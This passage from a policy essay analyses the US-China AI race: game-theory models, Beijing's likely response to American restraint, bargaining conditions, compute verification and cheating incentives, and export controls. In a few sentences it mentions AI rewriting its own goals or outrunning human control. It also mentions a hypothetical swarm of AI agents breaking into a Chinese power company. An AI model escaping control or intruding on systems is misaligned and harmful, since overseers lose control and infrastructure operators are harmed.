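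That is a good reason not to race from a tie, but America leads by about six months, which puts it somewhere between the two starting positions. If self-improvement makes each further month of lead more valuable, then by Goldstein and Salib's reasoning the leader has more reason to race. Calling off the race also requires both sides, and an American law that slowed only American companies would leave America hoping that China slowed down too.

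Misjudged odds can also prevent a truce. Suppose winning is as good as losing is bad, and each country thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Both would choose to race, though at least one must be wrong. Rendall and colleagues expect such mistakes, because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models don't include a follower that draws on the leader's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, one team's capability has no effect on another's. If Chinese developers depend on quickly copying American advances, they have less to copy when America holds back and more when it races, so neither country gains as much by racing alone. In the first payoff table, suppose this dependence raises the restrained country's chance of winning from 25 to 40 per cent. The extra reward for racing alone then falls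 from 20 points to 8, less than the 10 points a country loses by racing, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Better defences against copying would restore part of America's gain from racing alone, because racing would then leave China further behind.

Copying can also reduce the reward for being first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a follower might benefit from the leader's efforts, perhaps more than the leader does, and that this would change both countries' choices.

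Treating each country as one player leaves out the competition between its companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also race one another. For four American teams and one Chinese team, with maximum hostility and capabilities known to all, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an 83 per cent risk of disaster. If the American teams acted as one, the risk would fall to 67 per cent, even without Chinese cooperation. A shared safety rule could bring some of that benefit without a merger.

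Rules in two countries might not be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could afford to build a frontier model today, but if the necessary computing became much cheaper, the least careful project could decide the outcome for everyone.

The simplest models also give both sides equal chances, although America has far more chips. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger known lead lets the leader be more careful, which is an argument for export controls. But how careful the leader can be also depends on the follower's hostility, because a more hostile follower would risk more to avoid losing. Suppose controls raised America's lead from 0.4 to 0.5, but also convinced Beijing that an American victory would be a disaster, raising its hostility from 0.5 to 1. America's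 safety level would then fall from 0.8 to 0.5. These figures are invented, and controls might instead widen the lead a lot and hardly change Chinese attitudes.

An unequal race also changes who wants a ban. Suppose America has an 80 per cent chance of winning if both countries build superintelligence, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing. By the reasoning in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, America would prefer a race to a mutual ban if the chance of catastrophe were below about 6 per cent. Between 6 and 10 per cent, it would prefer the ban but be tempted to cheat. Above 10 per cent, it would keep to the ban if it trusted China to do so.

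With a 20 per cent chance of winning, China would prefer a mutual ban at any level of risk. If the Chinese government saw the odds this way, it would have more reason than Washington to want an agreement. If America's advantage in chips is likely to shrink in the 2030s, Washington would also have a reason to negotiate early, while it still had more to offer in return for Chinese restraint.

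## How Beijing would respond to American restraint

If America slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy and would probably lose some speed. The party could offset part of that loss with money, chips and electricity, or it could choose to go slower too. Its choice would depend on what it wants from AI and on whether it believed America had really slowed down.

### What China is trying to achieve

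In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many other industries, and are not aiming for AGI. Their AI Plus initiative promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.

China's AI spending fits this description. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A government that expected the first country with AGI to rule the others would probably try harder to keep up. It might at least make its companies pool their chips, but as of late 2026 they were still competing for them.

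Some evidence points the other way. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. The state's new $138 billion venture capital fund fits the AI Plus programme, since robots and other physical uses of AI are a key target. But Chan compares China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, and those chips could be used in factories or to train a frontier model.

Chan thinks China concentrates on efficiency and everyday use partly because it lacks chips and capital. If so, its priorities could change once it has more of both. People who see AI Plus as a lasting preference will expect Beijing to react calmly to an American slowdown, while those who see it as a response to these shortages will worry more about the 2030s.

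Beijing's priorities don't fully determine what Chinese companies do. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. He says Chinese developers mostly compete with one another to survive, though the state can still direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake. So the response in the first months of an American slowdown would come mainly from companies that need customers.

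### Officials, state media and scholars

Chinese reactions to American calls for pacing AI development come from people with very different levels of authority. The government has said little about slowing down. According to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, when reporters asked about the proposals in September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering" but did not directly address the proposals.

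Chinese officials have been more forthcoming about the danger. Premier Li Qiang warned that the world risks "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments regulate too slowly, as The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control* reports. In an updated safety framework published on the same day as Guo's remarks, an official standards body said that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and that its speed might exceed human control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Amodei's reason for pacing is very similar, though the framework did not draw his conclusion.

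State media are much more hostile. China Daily compared the proposed coordination between American companies to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times described Amodei's plan as first smothering Chinese development to widen the gap, then offering Beijing conditional talks about slowing down. That description is fairly accurate about the order of Amodei's steps, but it leaves out his fear of losing control of AI. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert quoted by Qi, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

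Some of China's senior AI scholars responded to Amodei and Altman at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Gao Wen, who directs a large laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and markets should set the pace, rather than powerful people with interests at stake. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and said companies should have to report incidents.

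Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he believes self-improvement has already begun, but would rather monitor models' behaviour than slow development. His warning is a reason not to rely on monitoring, which may detect the problem too late.

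These scholars advise the government but do not make its decisions. They disagree with Amodei less than the headlines suggest. A model that rewrites its own goals is close to what he fears most. If Beijing wrote Gao's exception into law, the law could cover some of the same research as Amodei's speed limit.

### Would China continue, accelerate or slow down?

The most predictable response is for Beijing to continue as before. In July, Hajdari found no sign that it wanted to slow down. An American limit on frontier training would give Beijing no reason to stop putting robots in factories or publishing open models, and companies such as Moonshot would still need new models to sell.

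Beijing might instead accelerate, out of fear or because it saw an opportunity. If America halted for a year, China could pass it and claim the lead. But Chinese researchers would find it hard to know what to build, because they would have to try new approaches without American results to follow. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), says they can usually reproduce something within months once others have shown that it works. He thinks too few of them will bet on an approach that nobody has tried.

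Brundage and Werner argue in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that Beijing might take extreme steps if it feared that American AI threatened the party's rule, such as combining its AI companies into a national champion or bringing forward plans to invade Taiwan. They think China could build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than America could. China has the power stations to run one, since Chan reports that it added more than 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, but it would struggle to fill one with good chips.

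Most of the evidence that Beijing accelerates in response to American actions comes from cases of pressure, not restraint. Chan says American technology controls in Trump's first term and again in 2022 and 2023 sharply accelerated China's chip programme. There has never been a binding American slowdown in AI, so nobody has seen how Beijing would react to one. The record therefore offers little support for the hawks' claim that restraint would make China speed up, but it can't rule that out.

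China could also slow down for its own reasons. It has already held back purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its chipmakers, and Graylin describes this as China slowing its own laboratories. A government willing to slow AI development to protect an industry might also do so for safety, if it were frightened enough.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, gives a reason Beijing might restrain its own AI companies too. The party's first concern is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten that. But the think tank suspects that Beijing believes it has its own developers under control and is more afraid of an accident at an American company. If so, American restraint would remove much of the danger Beijing worries about without China having to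 do anything.

There is little sign that China would slow AI development on its own. Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, but the law will build on existing rules, which mostly govern products rather than the speed of research. Hajdari notes that China's pre-release review does not cover changes developers later make to a model. Many laboratories also lack the computing power for extensive safety training. A significant slowdown is more likely to come from an international agreement.

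### What each side would want from a bargain

On 8 September Bessent said America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Ma's complaint is almost the same with the countries reversed. If both governments mean what they say, each has a reason to slow down once the other does, as in the assurance game. The arrangement that follows is conditional restraint, in which each side slows down only while it can verify that the other is too, and speeds up again if it finds cheating.

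Chinese state television set out two conditions in late August, in a post that observers widely took as a signal of Beijing's position. The first was to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the second was for America to show that its rules bind its own companies, for example through outside audits. The post also mentioned joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could do serious harm.

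American safety laws could help meet the second condition. The Center for American Progress cites the audits Illinois will require and the limits Washington has already put on releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Opposing all such rules on the grounds that China won't follow them may therefore remove one reason it might.

The first condition raises a harder problem, because equal restraint favours whichever country is ahead. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries agree to work at half speed. America keeps its lead, and China now needs 14 months instead of seven to reach today's American level. Beijing could reasonably object that this would freeze it in second place. It would prefer a shared ceiling on dangerous capabilities, because China could keep working until it reached the ceiling too. Washington would like that much less, because it would give up its whole lead in return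 for stopping the most dangerous work.

The two governments could compromise by applying the ceiling only to certain kinds of research, such as AI that designs its successors without supervision, and keep competing in everything else. This is close to what Gao would accept and to IFP's proposal to act only when companies cross set thresholds. Alternatively, America could offer China access to computing power or other technology in exchange for accepting a fixed gap.

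### What inspectors would have to see

Brundage and Werner expect the two countries to verify an agreement by tracking the use of computing power. Inspectors would first need to know roughly how many advanced chips each country has and where they are. They would then have to check what the largest clusters are doing, which is hard to tell from outside.

Counting China's AI chips would be difficult, because estimates of the total may be wrong by a factor of ten. If Beijing handed over a list of 2.5 million chips, American inspectors could not tell whether it had left out another 300,000. Devices that report a chip's location would help with American chips, but China is using more of its own. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 per cent before 2023. As the Chinese share grows, Washington will depend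 more on Beijing's cooperation. Inspectors could get a better count by watching the few factories that make advanced chips, if both countries let them in.

Limits on automated research would be even harder to verify. A large training run uses many chips for weeks, but experiments on new methods can be small and spread over many sites. A country could keep its big clusters idle, as promised, while its researchers improved the methods they would use when the agreement ended.

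Verification technology is still so immature that IFP wants CAISI and the industry to form a consortium to prototype it, run prize competitions and provide hardware for testing it. IFP also wants research programmes at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other side's help, which would be useful even if talks failed.

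Washington and Beijing could test verification tools together before agreeing to any limits. Brundage and Werner cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out their methods by measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In an AI version, each country could run a known training job in a test data centre and check whether the other's inspectors can identify it. IFP similarly wants to use the bilateral dialogue to prepare verification measures in advance.

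### What cheating could gain

The more a country can gain by cheating before the other side responds, the better the inspections have to be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that both countries have halted, China is seven months behind, and it runs a secret project at some fraction of its normal speed.

| Speed of the secret project | Gain after six months | Time to erase a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
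| Normal | 6 months | 7 months |
| Half | 3 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 1.5 months | 28 months |

A secret Chinese project would probably be slow, because it would have to avoid the largest data centres and would have no new American models to copy. If it ran at half speed and America needed two months to restart its own work, China would only have drawn level even if inspectors took a year to find the project. If they inspected every three months, with a 40 per cent chance of finding it each time, they would have an 87 per cent chance of finding it within a year.

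So verification can be far from perfect and still protect the American lead for a while. It would have to be much better if AI were close to improving itself. If the secret project sped up to twice the normal pace, China would catch up in three and a half months, perhaps after only one inspection.

Beijing has even more to fear from cheating. If both countries agreed to pause and America secretly worked at half speed for eight months, its lead would grow from seven months to 11. China therefore needs proof that America has stopped, although American officials usually discuss verification as a way to catch China. A Chinese demand to audit American companies is not necessarily a delaying tactic.

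### The dialogue since May 2026

In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When they met again in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups the meeting produced.

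The summer's events show why an incident channel would be useful. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that it was an accident and not an attack. The channel doesn't require either country to slow down, or even to prevent the accident.

On 10 November Bessent said the next meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military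 actions on its own. In the vaguer Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". The pledge may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but outsiders would find it hard to check, and it does not limit the race to build better models.

Progress on the incident channel is hard to see. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides were due to settle the details within days. In December The Free Press Journal still described the status of both the channel and the dialogue as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen on AI. Gong wanted the two governments to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must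 report. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A bargain on pacing looks much further away, and Washington is an obstacle as well as Beijing. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said America opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Washington has never offered Beijing mutual restraint, so Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is a plausible but untested prediction.

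### Do export controls help or hinder a deal?

IFP argues that a longer American lead would give Washington time and leverage. It says American chips still supply most of China's AI computing power, so Washington could offer more of them, or threaten to cut them off, to get Beijing to slow down. This only works if Washington would really relax its export controls on chips. If Beijing expects those controls to stay whatever it does, it gains nothing by slowing down.

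China's response would also depend on what Washington offers. More H200s would win few concessions, since China has ordered few of them, according to Bessent. China would probably concede more for EUV machines or the newest chips, but America could not take them back if China cheated. Rented computing may be the best thing to trade. Many Chinese companies want it, the data centre's owner can see roughly how much they use, and America can press the owner to end the service if China breaks its promises. America could gain more by offering to relax the November 2026 rule on remote access than by keeping it as a permanent ban.

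Critics answer that controls destroy both the leverage and the goodwill. Graylin expects China to depend less on America as the two countries build separate chip industries, which would leave Washington with less to bargain with. He adds that every diplomatic channel closed because of chips is "a safety conversation not happening". Tighter controls also damage goodwill by making even a sincere safety proposal look like containment, as the Global Times' reading of pacing shows.

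The events of November suggest that the critics exaggerate how much controls stop the two sides from talking. Washington announced its rule on rented computing three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still met and made a pledge on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports new friction over the chip limits and quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thinks both sides may prefer to build trust on easier subjects such as farm trade first. But the pledge did not require either government to give up anything at the frontier, so it shows little about whether they could agree to major concessions.

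Export controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to hide smuggled chips from inspectors, since declaring them would mean admitting to evading American rules. Verification depends on an accurate count of chips, and hidden ones would make the count too low. Negotiators could solve this with an amnesty for chips that companies declare by a certain date, though American hawks would object to rewarding smugglers.

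The case for using chip controls as leverage is stronger for now, because access to American chips is still worth a lot to China and an agreement would depend more on inspection than on goodwill. But to use the controls this way, Washington should bargain while China is still short of chips and say in advance which controls it would relax in exchange for which kinds of restraint.
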